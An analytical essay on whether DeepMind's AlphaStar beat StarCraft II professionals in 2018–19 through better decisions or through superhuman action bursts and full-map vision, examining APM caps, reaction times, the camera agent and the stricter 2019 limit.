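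However, that small share of the time is a poor measure of how much the bursts mattered. Another commenter replied that a few seconds of superhuman clicking can have a large effect when the stakes are high, and in game 2 the burst came in the deciding fight.

The two advantages also reinforce each other. Unlike a person, AlphaStar did not become less accurate when it acted faster. A viewer compared it to a human player who could slow the game to a fifth of its speed at crucial moments. Such a player would make more clicks and place each one more accurately. The games against MaNa cannot show how much each advantage contributed, because AlphaStar had both in every fight.

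A reader who replied to Korzekwa concluded from this that even if a program and a person were limited to the same number of useful combat actions, the program could still have a considerable mechanical advantage, because the person would sometimes misclick or fail to find the right unit in time.

### Several fronts at once

AlphaStar did not have to move a camera around the map in the December games, so the distance between its three groups of Stalkers in game 4 did not make them harder to control. To control them as closely, MaNa would have had to jump between three places, find the damaged units in each, and remember what was happening in the other two.

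Vinyals said that a game could take two to three times as many moves with view movements as without. By that estimate, an agent that had to move its view as a person does would spend at least half its moves doing so, whereas AlphaStar could use all of its moves to give orders.

Seeing the whole map also helped AlphaStar react. When MaNa tried to attack with Dark Templars, which are invisible apart from a faint shimmer, AlphaStar began building Observers, units that reveal them, as soon as the Templars came into range. Irpan doubted that a person could have responded so quickly. A person has to be looking at the right part of the map and notice the shimmer among everything else on the screen.

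Some viewers thought this breadth of control mattered more than speed. One wrote that AlphaStar had outmanoeuvred MaNa by being everywhere at once. Another reader of Korzekwa doubted that a robot could have managed the Stalker fight if it had to look at a real screen and switch between groups to check their health.

### MaNa's assessment

The day after the broadcast, someone asked the two professionals whether AlphaStar had won through decisions or mechanics. MaNa said that unit control was clearly the best part of AlphaStar's game, and that AlphaStar had won every game in which the two sides had similar numbers of units. He said there had not been many crucial decisions, so "its mechanics were the reason for victory".

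MaNa had sounded more impressed by AlphaStar's strategy in the comment that DeepMind published with the results. He praised its advanced moves and varied strategies, and said the games had made him realise how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The two statements are compatible, because a player who usually wins by forcing errors loses his main advantage against a program that rarely makes them in a fight.

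MaNa knew these games better than any spectator, but he played only five, each against a different agent. His distinction between decisions and mechanics is also less clear in a fight. Irpan pointed out that good control depends on many rapid decisions about when to attack or withdraw, based on the units nearby and where the rest of the enemy army might be. He found AlphaStar's judgement in these decisions impressive, although he agreed that its control was superhuman and the contest unfair.

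MaNa said AlphaStar's weakness was that it kept building basic units and made almost nothing more advanced. This hurt it in the exhibition game on 24 January, when a new agent again massed Stalkers and MaNa again built Immortals, which this time defeated them.

The new agent had to move a camera around the map, and Korzekwa noticed that it was less willing to split its forces and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. MaNa kept flying Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base in a Warp Prism transport. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, which gave MaNa time to build up his own. A single Phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot down transports, would probably have stopped him, but AlphaStar built Oracles, which cannot attack air units.

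The exhibition game is a poor test of how Stalkers would fare against Immortals without control of the whole map, because too much else had changed. The new agent had trained for only half as long as those that beat MaNa in December, and according to one viewer it never had a large group of Stalkers with Blink. MaNa had also had five games to learn what to expect.

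## DeepMind's account of the wins and the objections to it

In the post that announced the matches, DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's ten wins over TLO and MaNa to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making". It denied that the wins came from a higher click rate, faster reactions, or the raw interface, which let AlphaStar see and command units anywhere on the map without moving a camera. On 29 January 2019, five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification that weakened its argument about click rate, but it kept its conclusion.

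| Explanation DeepMind rejected | Evidence DeepMind gave |
|---|---|
| Higher click rate | AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO |
| Faster reactions | AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed |
| Raw interface | AlphaStar shifted its attention around the map about as often as the professionals, and a version that had to move a camera was almost as strong |

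The most direct test of the first two explanations would have been to slow AlphaStar down and see whether it still won. DeepMind reported no such test in January. It relied on averages over whole games, which are a poor guide when a few seconds can decide the result.

### Average APM

The largest gap in the APM figures, between AlphaStar and TLO, is the least informative. DeepMind's clarification attributed TLO's high APM to rapid-fire hotkeys and to the key bindings he used to move units between stored groups. Irpan (2019) called the resulting inputs "phantom actions" because they did nothing in the game.

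MaNa is the better comparison for AlphaStar, whose average APM was 71% of his and 41% of TLO's. One viewer complained that the broadcast's chart combined the two professionals' figures, so that TLO's inflated numbers obscured MaNa's. The average for the two men is 534 APM, and AlphaStar's was just over half of that.

Even that comparison makes AlphaStar look more restrained than it was, because MaNa's total included selecting units and clicking on them for information, which AlphaStar did not need to do.

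Short bursts also barely raise a player's average APM. For example, a player who averages 277 APM over a ten-minute game makes 2,770 actions. If ten five-second bursts at 600 APM decide the result, they use 500 of those actions, leaving 2,270 for the other nine minutes and ten seconds, or about 248 APM. The bursts therefore raise the average only from 248 to 277, still far below MaNa's 390, even though the player acts more than twice as fast during them as in the rest of the game.

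DeepMind's chart did contain a sign of this, since it plotted how often each player reached each rate as well as the averages. Irpan pointed out that AlphaStar had a lower average than MaNa but a longer tail, meaning it spent a small part of its time at rates MaNa did not reach.

In its clarification, DeepMind conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than those of both players. Effective APM leaves out empty commands, so AlphaStar was sometimes faster at giving orders that did something. Its lower average APM therefore could not rule out click rate as the reason it won. The averages showed only that AlphaStar was slower most of the time, and Korzekwa later found by measurement that it was fastest during fights.

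Some of the press had already accepted the averages. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* took them to mean that AlphaStar had not won through superhuman speed. The writer was more suspicious of a remark in the same passage of DeepMind's post that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise", and thought this precision could matter a lot.

### Average reaction time

The average delay of 350 milliseconds has a similar problem. Silver calculated it by adding the average wait of 250 milliseconds between observations of the game to about 100 milliseconds for computing and communication.

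But AlphaStar chose how long to wait between observations, and in a fight it could observe the game again after one 45-millisecond step. It would then respond to any event within about 145 milliseconds. An agent that took 125 milliseconds on 40% of its actions and 500 on the other 60% would still have an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds.

Silver's sum may also overstate the average reaction time. If AlphaStar looked at the game every 250 milliseconds, an event would on average happen halfway between two looks, and AlphaStar would notice it 125 milliseconds later, for a total of 225 milliseconds instead of 350. The average could reach 350 if the intervals between looks varied widely, since a random event is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. But that average would mostly reflect the long intervals and would not describe a fight in which the agent kept them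 short.

DeepMind published a histogram of the delays, and viewers estimated values from it by eye. One put the shortest delay at 67 milliseconds. Another thought almost a third were under 100 milliseconds and a few were around a second. These estimates are rough, and they don't fit well with Silver's statement that computing and communication alone took 100 milliseconds.

There is less evidence against DeepMind on reaction time than on click rate, however. A viewer who agreed that AlphaStar's control was too precise thought it sometimes looked like an excellent player on a slow connection, because it failed to pull units back even when it had plenty of time. DeepMind also made no concession about reactions like the one it made about bursts. The average reaction time cannot rule out very fast reactions in the deciding fights, but nobody has shown that AlphaStar won because of them.

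### The raw interface and the camera agent

DeepMind offered two arguments that the raw interface was not the reason AlphaStar won. The first was that AlphaStar still behaved as if its focus were limited, since it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa.

Shamus Young, a game developer and critic, answered this in The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* by comparing AlphaStar's shifts of attention to the movement of a person's eyes across a screen. A human player must also move the camera and bring the mouse back before giving an order, so a similar number of switches does not mean a similar handicap.

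The second argument rested on an experiment in which DeepMind trained two new agents against the existing league. One used the raw interface, and the other used a camera interface that let it see details and give orders only inside its current view. Within seven days, both had passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, with the camera agent only slightly behind. If the raw interface had been the main source of AlphaStar's strength, the camera agent should have been much further behind.

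This is the best evidence in the post, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one DeepMind drew. The leaderboard measured how agents did against one another. An agent can rank high there despite a weakness that no other agent exploits but that a person may find quickly. The raw interface may also help more against people, who have to divide their attention, than against other agents.

The experiment did not test speed either, because DeepMind did not report giving the two agents different APM limits. It offers at most an indirect hint about speed. If moving the camera used up part of the camera agent's allowance, that agent nearly kept up with fewer actions left for fighting. But its rating came from games against programs, so the rating can't show how much the bursts helped against a person.

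A later comparison by Vinyals and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to using a camera. They tested agents trained only to imitate people, without reinforcement learning, against the built-in Elite opponent. The agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the one with a camera won 87%. The camera agent failed to win about three times as often, and the results are about 220 Elo points apart. Further training might have narrowed or widened the gap.

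### What MaNa's win can show

The camera agent, trained for seven days, lost its one public game to MaNa on 24 January. Some viewers concluded that AlphaStar had needed the raw interface for its earlier wins.

One game is weak evidence for that. A poster in the discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* still expected the camera agent to win six or seven games out of ten. An agent with a 65% chance of winning would lose a single game 35% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would lose it 70% of the time. The loss is therefore twice as likely if the chance was 30%, which is a reason to lower one's estimate but doesn't settle the matter.

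The camera was also only one of three possible causes of the loss that Korzekwa considered:

1. The agent could not cope with having to control a camera.
2. It had not trained for long enough.
3. AlphaStar had obvious weaknesses all along, and MaNa had now found one.

He thought the first two were mainly responsible. The December agents that beat MaNa had trained for a week longer than those that played TLO and had won 94% of their league games against them, so an extra week could make a large difference.

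However, blaming the loss on too little training creates a problem for DeepMind's own argument, because the camera agent had passed 7,000 MMR within the same seven days. If that rating accurately reflected its strength against people, the agent was already strong enough, and lack of training does not explain much. If the agent was too undertrained to face a professional, the rating was unreliable, and so was the comparison between the two interfaces. DeepMind could still say that a strong agent had a bad game, but then the training explanation would be unnecessary.

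Korzekwa's third cause is harder to rule out. One viewer saw the agent's repeated retreats to deal with MaNa's transport as a gap in understanding, since using a camera did not require so large a response. Korzekwa could not tell whether the December agents had the same weakness, because that depended on whether their training opponents had ever attacked this way.

The transport may not have been decisive, since a poster in the same discussion reported that MaNa said the drops had not won him the game. Another viewer thought that AlphaStar was so far ahead after eight minutes that a professional could have taken over and won easily. In his view, it then failed to develop the stronger units and upgrades that a longer game requires. If he was right, AlphaStar lost because of its long-term decision-making, which DeepMind had credited for the earlier wins.

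A commenter on LessWrong suggested that MaNa had also had more time to prepare and warm up since December. The commenter thought that the December agents might have been unusually good against people by chance, in which case a new agent would probably do worse whatever interface it used.

When asked about the loss the next day, Silver said it was hard to know why AlphaStar loses "or indeed win[s]" any individual game. He named the camera, the shorter training and the different opponents as possible reasons. His caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to the ten wins, which DeepMind had explained with a cause.

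### Whether DeepMind misled its audience

Aleksi Pietikäinen made the harshest criticism in an essay that Boing Boing reported. He wrote that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, although DeepMind claimed to have kept it within physical human limits. He thought the company probably knew it had failed to do so. His theory of why DeepMind had allowed such speed involved the spam clicking that AlphaStar learned from people.

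AlphaStar's control in some fights was beyond what any professional was known to do, and the clarification concedes part of this. There is much less evidence for the charge that DeepMind knew about it. DeepMind released all the replays on the day of the broadcast, which let others measure AlphaStar's speed, and Vinyals gave the exact caps when viewers asked. Boing Boing's writer suspected that DeepMind had made an honest mistake because it too was misled by AlphaStar's fairly low average speed.

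Irpan defended DeepMind's individual statements as true. AlphaStar's average APM was below that of the professionals, and DeepMind had consulted players about the limits. But viewers took these statements to mean that AlphaStar would play like a very good human, and felt that DeepMind had broken an "implied contract" when AlphaStar did something no human could. Irpan thought nobody would have been upset if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM throughout, because DeepMind would never have described that play as human.

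His defence covers the averages and the consultation, but not the claim that AlphaStar won through better decisions "rather than" speed. Even accurate averages can't establish what caused the wins.

Young (2019) made a similar distinction in a note on his blog. He had no real objection to AlphaStar, or even to match conditions that favoured it, but he objected to the impression that it had played with human-like speed and perception. In his column he also disputed DeepMind's statement that the matches took place "without any game restrictions". The professionals had to play Protoss on the one map AlphaStar knew, and they met a different agent in every game.

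The last condition took away one of a human player's main strengths, the ability to adapt to an opponent between games. A professional who notices that an opponent leaves a base undefended can attack it in the next game, but MaNa and TLO never played the same agent twice. TLO was not told that the agents were different. A reader replied to Young that professionals also bring several prepared strategies to a match, and that AlphaStar was at a greater disadvantage because it learned nothing from one game to the next. Young answered that AlphaStar's inability to adapt was the point, because the format stopped the human from adapting too.

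In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) mentioned friends who wanted to see a professional play many games against the same agent, which would have shown how quickly a person could learn to exploit it. He considered this format a harder test for AlphaStar and did not expect DeepMind to adopt it.

Korzekwa's informal survey gives some idea of how widespread the doubts were. He collected 20 usable answers from friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group on Facebook. Of 12 factors, they rated AlphaStar's peak APM and its freedom from the camera as the most important in its wins over MaNa. The group was small, its members mostly knew each other or Korzekwa, and the survey measured only their opinions about what decided the games.

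### Speed as part of the skill

A poster in the discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that DeepMind had wanted to show AlphaStar outstrategizing people, but AlphaStar had mostly "outmuscled" them with bursts of fast, accurate actions. Another critic joked that TLO and MaNa had not come away wishing they had thought of controlling Stalkers that fast.

The former semi-professional who argued that human hands are fast enough for such control rejected the contrast between muscle and strategy, since he saw fast thinking as the skill itself. He compared AlphaStar's opponents to a person playing speed chess against DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. Anyone can move the pieces fast enough, he argued, but the person would lose because the program finds better moves sooner.

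He expected that a program with a mouse, a keyboard and human-like control of its hands would make largely the same "inhuman" plays. This is the weakest part of his argument, because no one had tried it, and human-like hands would have made AlphaStar less than perfectly precise.

His broader point is stronger, but it does not justify DeepMind's explanation. If fast thinking and good decisions are the same skill, a player with more of it will give more useful orders per second, so it makes no sense to credit the wins to its decisions and dismiss its click rate.

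There is good evidence that speed alone was not enough to win. An administrator of a StarCraft II bot league wrote that some bots exceeded 70,000 APM and still lost to opponents that made better decisions. He added that ten years of work on bots had not solved the decision-making that good control requires. Irpan noted that before AlphaStar, nobody knew whether a bot could beat a professional even with no limit on its speed.

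These facts show that AlphaStar needed good decisions to win, but not that good decisions would have been enough at a human speed. An army of Stalkers was a sensible choice for a player who could control them as AlphaStar did, and probably a bad one for anyone else. Games in which AlphaStar had both good decisions and speed are not enough to separate the effects of the two.

Another commenter on LessWrong called AlphaStar's achievement the StarCraft equivalent of mastering blitz chess, in which players have only a few minutes for the whole game. He suggested playing StarCraft II at a tenth of its normal speed, which would give a person ten times as long for each decision and click. A program that still won would have to be better at something other than acting under time pressure.

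### A fair fight or a useful measurement

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argued in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no contest between a person and a program can be completely fair. They listed seven ways the two can differ: what they perceive, how they act, how much they have played, what knowledge others have given them, their computing power, their emotions, and their common sense. Much of the argument about AlphaStar's fairness, by contrast, rested on the assumption that the right limit would put it and its opponents on equal terms.

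An APM cap limits only how fast AlphaStar acts, and a camera limits only what it sees. Under any cap, AlphaStar would still have up to 200 years of practice and be immune to nerves. A person, though, knows many things about the world that AlphaStar did not. Canaan and colleagues concluded that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on fully equal terms.

They also offered a reason why the objections to AlphaStar centred on speed and the camera. Rules for human competition usually deal with differences in perception and action, for instance by separating athletes into weight classes, but treat greater experience or steadier nerves as part of a player's skill. Viewers may have applied the same convention to AlphaStar.

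One of Korzekwa's readers thought the purpose of an APM limit was to remove a confounding factor, not to make the match fair. A confounding factor is something other than the quality being measured that could also explain the result. If DeepMind wanted to measure strategy, he argued, it had to make sure that speed could not account for a win, even if the program's chances were then unequal.

A fair match and a test of strategy can require different limits. A fair match needs a cap that matches human ability, which is hard to define. A test of strategy can use a cap that is clearly stricter than that, because if the program still wins, superior speed is not a plausible explanation. A loss is less informative, because the program might have had the better strategy but too few actions to carry it out.

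Another reader proposed a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds on every command, which he thought would make a high APM and perfect accuracy much less useful. AlphaStar already averaged 350 milliseconds, but it could react faster on some actions and keep the same average. A fixed delay would apply to every action, including those in a fight.

The right limit also depends on how the result will be used. People who hope to learn new strategies from AlphaStar need it to rely on control they can match. Irpan thought it was too early to say whether players should copy its heavy use of Stalkers, which might work only with superhuman control. A limit may not be useful at all in practical work, where Canaan and colleagues pointed out that acting very often and taking in a great deal of information can be an advantage, even if it seems unfair in a game.

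DeepMind had said it wanted a benchmark for decision-making, so the measurement view fits its aims best. To get closer to an answer, Irpan suggested tightening the APM limits, perhaps with a cap on periods as short as one second, and training AlphaStar again. If superhuman control of Stalkers had kept it from learning better strategies, it would then have to find them. If it could win without changing its strategy, he wrote, that would also be good to know.

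## Why AlphaStar saved its actions for fights

An agent that can take only a limited number of actions per minute will win more often if it saves them for when each one matters most, which in StarCraft II is usually during a fight. AlphaStar could learn to do this because it chose how long to wait between actions and was rewarded in training for winning. Aleksi Pietikäinen, who accused DeepMind of misdescribing the matches, thought the cap was loose enough to allow superhuman bursts because AlphaStar had learned clicking habits from people, but there is much less evidence for this.

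### The best use of a limited number of actions

Suppose an agent may take at most B actions in a minute. Let a(t) be the number of actions it takes in second t, and v(t) the amount that each of them adds to its chance of winning. If it can take at most m actions in any one second, its problem is to choose a(t) so as to maximise

∑ v(t)·a(t), subject to ∑ a(t) ≤ B and 0 ≤ a(t) ≤ m.

The best plan is to take m actions in the most valuable second, then m in the next most valuable, and so on until the B actions run out. Any other plan takes an action in some second t while taking fewer than m in a more valuable second s. Moving that action from t to s would raise the total value by v(s) − v(t), so that plan is not the best.

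Suppose a player takes 300 actions in a minute that includes one ten-second fight, and each action is worth 5 points during the fight and 1 point at any other time.

| Plan | Actions in the fight | Actions elsewhere | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Fight first, under all four of DeepMind's caps | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Fight first, under the one-minute cap alone | 224 | 76 | 1,196 |

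The last row assumes one command at every game step. DeepMind's caps over shorter periods prevented this, but the agent could still gain 40% over spreading its actions evenly.

In this model, the agent would use as many orders as it could in the fight before using any elsewhere, even if an order there were worth 1.1 points instead of 5, because every order in the same second has the same value. In a real fight, the first order might save a badly damaged Stalker while the tenth achieves very little. The agent should then add orders to the fight only until the next one would be worth no more there than elsewhere.

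For example, suppose the value of a second's actions is w·log a(t), so that each extra action adds less than the one before, and w is twice as large in the fight. An extra action is then worth about w/a(t), so the agent should act twice as fast in the fight as outside it. If it takes x actions a second outside, the minute's total is 10·2x + 50·x = 300, so x is about 4.3, or 257 actions per minute (APM) outside the fight and 514 during it. DeepMind's 15-second and 30-second caps would trim this plan slightly, but a two-to-one difference in value still produces a large burst.

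Researchers have studied the same problem in simpler settings. *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization* (2021) gives the example of a tank in the game BattleCity that has only three missiles and so must fire sparingly. In *Timing is Everything* (2022), Mguni, Sootla and colleagues describe a program in which one part proposes an action and another decides whether to take it, blocking any action whose expected benefit is smaller than the penalty for acting. They proved that a basic version of this method learns the best policy, and extended it to agents with a fixed number of actions. Under a cap, an agent has reason to save actions even without a penalty, because each one it takes leaves fewer for later.

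AlphaStar could save actions only for a fight less than a minute away, because its allowance kept renewing and the longest cap covered only 60 seconds. Actions it left unused in the second minute of a game did not help in the eighth. Saving actions is easier for the attacker, who decides when the fight starts.

AlphaStar's brief bursts are not evidence that it was trying to evade the limit. One viewer of the January 2019 broadcast compared them to the way cheaters in online games use superhuman aids only now and then to avoid a ban. Cheaters do this to hide from someone, but AlphaStar had a reason to concentrate its actions in the fight even if nobody was watching. Doing so is the solution to the budget problem, which includes no information about why the cap exists or who is watching.

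AlphaStar also did not need to learn that people are slow. Its training opponents were other programs playing at the same speed, as a poster pointed out in the discussion of Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all*. Quick control of Stalkers can still help against an equally quick opponent, and a strategy that works between two fast programs may then work far better against a person, although nothing in training aimed at that result. The poster therefore went too far in concluding that it made no sense to say AlphaStar had developed strategies that relied on a speed advantage.

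### Whether AlphaStar was short of actions

The model assumes that the agent would act more often if the cap allowed it. That was probably true of AlphaStar in its fastest fights, but it is doubtful over a whole minute, since AlphaStar seems to have used only about a third of the actions the 60-second cap allowed.

The replays Korzekwa studied show that AlphaStar acted slowly between fights, but they don't show that it gave anything up by doing so. A player with little to do at its base will give few orders there with or without a cap on actions.

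AlphaStar may also have stayed idle at times to save minerals rather than actions. When asked how AlphaStar learned to save money for an expensive building, Silver answered that it could commit in advance to doing nothing for a while.

The shorter caps are more likely to have forced AlphaStar to choose which tasks to use its actions on. After ten seconds of fighting at full speed, an agent has no actions left for the next five seconds, even if its base comes under attack. TLO made a similar point when viewers complained about AlphaStar's speed, saying that it could decide how to assign its limited actions but might make itself vulnerable by using them all on one task. He had also found the agents worse at multitasking than he expected.

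The public replays could help settle whether AlphaStar was saving actions for fights or just had little use for them at other times. If it was saving them, its action rate should drop below its usual quiet level just before a planned attack. A more direct test would be to train another agent with the same 5-second and 15-second caps but no limit over longer periods. That agent would act more often between fights if the original had been saving actions, and about as often if it had not.

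### How training could change the waiting times

As Silver explained, AlphaStar learned how long to wait between actions first from human replays and then through reinforcement learning. Mathieu and colleagues describe the first stage for their later agents and say it is similar to AlphaStar's. They keep only the moments in a replay when the player acted, and label each with the number of game steps until the next. The network learns to predict both the player's order and this number. It predicts the type of order before the wait, so it can learn to wait less after an attack than after starting a building.

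Without this step the network would mostly learn to do nothing. An 11-minute game has about 15,000 steps, and the players in Mathieu and colleagues' data acted on only about one in 12. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes another StarCraft II program that uses learned waiting times for the same reason. Learned waiting times may also help in the second stage. *At Human Speed* (2018) suggested that an agent able to decide not to act might learn more effectively, because the credit for a win is divided among fewer actions.

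In the second stage, most agents were rewarded only for the result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Vinyals described extra goals for some agents, such as a bonus for winning with at least one Disruptor (a Protoss unit that damages a whole area), but none of these goals concerned speed. An early win counted no more than a late one, so waiting did not directly reduce the reward.

Such a reward can still change the waits. Suppose that in a certain kind of fight the network picks a short wait half the time and a long wait half the time. It goes on to win 52% of games after a short wait and 50% after a long one. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the network's settings after each game in proportion to

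(G − V) · ∇ log π(wait | situation).

G is the result of the game, V is the result the network expected, and π is the probability it gave to the wait it chose. The last factor, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the network's settings to make that wait more likely.

In the example, the average result is 0.04 after a short wait and 0 after a long one, and the network predicts 0.02. G − V therefore averages +0.02 for short waits and −0.02 for long ones, so short waits become more common in such fights. A difference this small can't be detected in a single game, but Vinyals estimated that the most experienced agents had practiced for about 10 million games.

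The caps can teach an agent to wait longer between orders before a fight. If it has just used up its allowance on unimportant orders, DeepMind's software drops the order that would have saved a Stalker. The agent then loses slightly more often, and training makes such busy moments before a fight less likely. The network can learn this without being told about the caps, because the dropped orders affect its results. This only works if the caps applied during training as well as in the matches, and Vinyals doesn't say whether they did.

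AlphaStar's actual learning rule was more elaborate. In the 2019 version, Vinyals and colleagues separately updated the type of action, the wait before the next action and the remaining choices, so training could adjust the timing of an order without changing the order itself. They also penalised agents for making choices less like those of a network trained only to imitate people. Silver described a similar penalty for the December 2018 agents, meant to keep them trying human-like moves. It would have kept their timing closer to that of the human replays.

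It is unknown how much of the bunching came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. People may already give more orders in fights, when selections and other inputs that AlphaStar did not need aren't counted. DeepMind could find out by comparing how long an agent waits between actions in fights before and after reinforcement learning. If the waits were already short after imitation, AlphaStar mostly copied its bursts from people, and if they became much shorter during reinforcement learning, it learned them by winning.

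### Spam clicking and the loose cap

In his 2019 essay *An Analysis On How Deepmind's Starcraft 2 AI's Superhuman Speed…*, which Boing Boing summarised, Pietikäinen offered a reason why DeepMind allowed as many as 50 actions in five seconds. Some steps of his argument are much better supported than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar learned spam clicking from human replays | Vinyals confirmed that the agents spammed and thought it might come from imitation |
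| Under a tight cap, spam left too few useful actions | Inferred from a remark by Vinyals about early agents |
| DeepMind loosened the cap for this reason | Inferred; Vinyals said the values came from human statistics |
| AlphaStar then used the extra actions for superhuman control | The replays show the bursts, and DeepMind conceded that some exceeded both players' effective rates |

Vinyals said the agents also repeated move orders, gave their workers needless commands and flicked the camera around early in the game. But the December agents could not have copied MaNa's rapid switching between groups, because they did not select units as a separate action.

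Suppose that four out of five of an agent's commands are empty spam. Under a cap of 15 actions in five seconds, it gets three useful orders, too few to keep pulling damaged units out of a fight. Under a cap of 50 it gets ten, which may be enough for it to learn that good control wins games. If it later stops spamming in fights, all 50 actions become useful, and the cap that suited it early in training is far too loose.

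In this version of the argument, Pietikäinen's claims that AlphaStar wasted its clicks and that it won through a superhuman number of useful ones can both be true, at different stages of training or in different parts of a game. Several readers had objected that the two claims contradicted each other.

The evidence for the second step is Vinyals's reply to a suggestion to train AlphaStar at low APM. He said the team had tried very low limits early on, and those agents "did not micro at all". He didn't mention spam, and the budget model predicts the same result without spam. An agent with very few actions should use them for whatever matters most, and building workers and troops may come before controlling each soldier. Control may also be harder to learn at low speed, because pulling a soldier back achieves little if the agent has no action left to send it in again.

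Commenters on the essay doubted that spam could have forced DeepMind to do anything. One proposed a very small penalty for each click. Another possibility was to remove the spam from the replays before training by deleting commands that changed nothing or that the player replaced almost at once. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* similarly cut each chain of camera movements in about 18,000 replays down to the last position, though the purpose was to make the movements easier to imitate.

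Such a filter would be harder to build for orders to units, since repeating an order sometimes has an effect. It would also lengthen the gaps between the remaining commands and so teach the agent to act more slowly. But DeepMind had the staff and computers to deal with these practical difficulties. A small penalty for each order would not have prevented the bursts anyway, because the benefit of saving a Stalker in a deciding fight would outweigh it.

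AlphaStar seems to have been able to stop spam clicking when that helped it win. Korzekwa saw no spam in its fastest bursts during fights, where spam could lose it games. When it had plenty of actions available, spam did little harm, so training did little to remove it. Pietikäinen's claim that AlphaStar was unable to unlearn the habit is therefore at most half right, though the penalty for departing from human play did discourage it from dropping human habits, including useless ones.

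DeepMind also may not have needed a loose cap to get a strong agent. In February 2019 Irpan expected a tighter limit on bursts to weaken AlphaStar's existing strategies, but suspected that it would find others with enough training time. He thought it more likely than not that AlphaStar could beat any professional within a year even if its bursts were capped at 700 APM, which he considered roughly MaNa's level.

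DeepMind's stricter 2019 limit did not count duplicate actions, so repeated commands could no longer use it up. The limit did not weaken the agent trained only by imitation, which should have been the most prone to spam, but this is therefore weak evidence against Pietikäinen's explanation.

Training four agents would separate the effect of spam from that of a low cap. Two would learn from the original replays and two from replays with the spam removed. In each pair, one agent would have a tight cap and the other a loose one. If Pietikäinen is right, the tightly capped agent trained without spam should learn to control its units in fights, while the one trained on the original replays should not. If neither learns to, the tight cap is too low for such control even without spam. Under the budget model, both loosely capped agents should act fastest in fights, whichever replays they learned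 from. In the experiments it published in 2019, DeepMind varied the cap but not the amount of spam in the replays.

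## The stricter limit of 2019

In its 2019 ladder games, AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, compared with 50 actions of any kind in December 2018. The new limit cut the largest five-second burst by more than half, but cut the maximum per minute by only about an eighth. AlphaStar could also still use all 22 actions within about one second. Even so, its play looked much more human than before, and TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limit, said its control no longer felt superhuman. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with all three races.

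### What the new limit counted

A layer of software between AlphaStar and the game enforced the limit. When DeepMind published the results, it explained that one agent action could combine a selection, an order and a target, which Blizzard's counter records as up to three actions. An agent that used all 22 of its allowed actions in five seconds on such orders could reach 66 on that counter, or 792 actions per minute (APM).

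Each camera movement also used up one of the 22 actions, although Blizzard's counter ignores them. An agent that moved its view four times in five seconds had 18 actions left for orders.

Duplicate actions did not count toward the limit. Vinyals and colleagues do not define a duplicate where they state the limit, but the obvious case is sending the same units to the same place twice. An agent action also had a setting for issuing an order several times, much as a person does by holding down a key. A Zerg agent may therefore have been able to turn a whole row of larvae into soldiers with an order that counted as one action.

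In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said AlphaStar also had limits over longer periods, which kept its average rate of actions reasonable. Neither the paper nor DeepMind's post gives the lengths of those periods or the values of the limits.

### Comparing the two limits

The five-second limit alone allows at most 22 × 12 = 264 actions in a minute. The table compares the old caps with what the new limit allows over the same periods. The unpublished limits over longer periods may have lowered the true 2019 figures, except in the first row.

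| Period | December 2018 | 2019, at most | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 | 56% |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 | 34% |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 132 | 18% |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 264 | 12% |

The new limit mattered most in short fights. Under the old caps, an agent could use 100 actions in a ten-second fight, twice as many as if it had spread its allowance evenly over the minute. Under the new limit it could use 44 (assuming a sliding window), the same rate as its maximum of 264 per minute. Actions it left unused in a quiet half minute no longer helped in the next fight, because the new allowance covered only five seconds at a time.

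These percentages compare different kinds of counts, because the old caps included duplicate actions and the new limit did not. If half of an agent's 50 actions under the old cap were duplicates, it had 25 useful actions, and the new limit of 22 was a reduction of only 12%. If more than 56% were duplicates, the new limit allowed it more useful actions than before.

Korzekwa saw no spam clicking in AlphaStar's fastest fights of December 2018, so the reduction in those fights was probably closer to 56% than to 12%. Over a whole minute, the new five-second limit may not have been stricter, because an agent that spent more than 12% of its 300 actions on duplicates under the old limit had fewer than 264 useful ones.

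### Twenty-two actions in one second

If AlphaStar issued one command per 45-millisecond game step, it would use its 22 actions in 990 milliseconds (22 × 45) and then have to stop for four seconds.

The old and new limits allow the same play for that first second, because the game's own steps restrict the agent to about 22 commands. After that, the December 2018 limit would have let the agent continue for another 28 commands, or about 1.3 seconds.

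AlphaStar may not have been able to act quite so fast against people. It took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an order, and if it had to finish each action before starting the next, 22 actions would have taken 2.4 seconds. But Vinyals and colleagues write that computers can precisely execute different actions "from step to step", which suggests they thought commands on consecutive steps were possible.

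The published paper mentions only the five-second window. Blizzard's July 2019 announcement of the ladder test, as quoted by Packt Hub, said that AlphaStar's restrictions capped its effective actions "per minute and per second". This could mean there was a separate cap on each second, which would have ruled out the fastest bursts. But the phrase may only describe rates, and Blizzard was writing about experimental agents three months before the final results.

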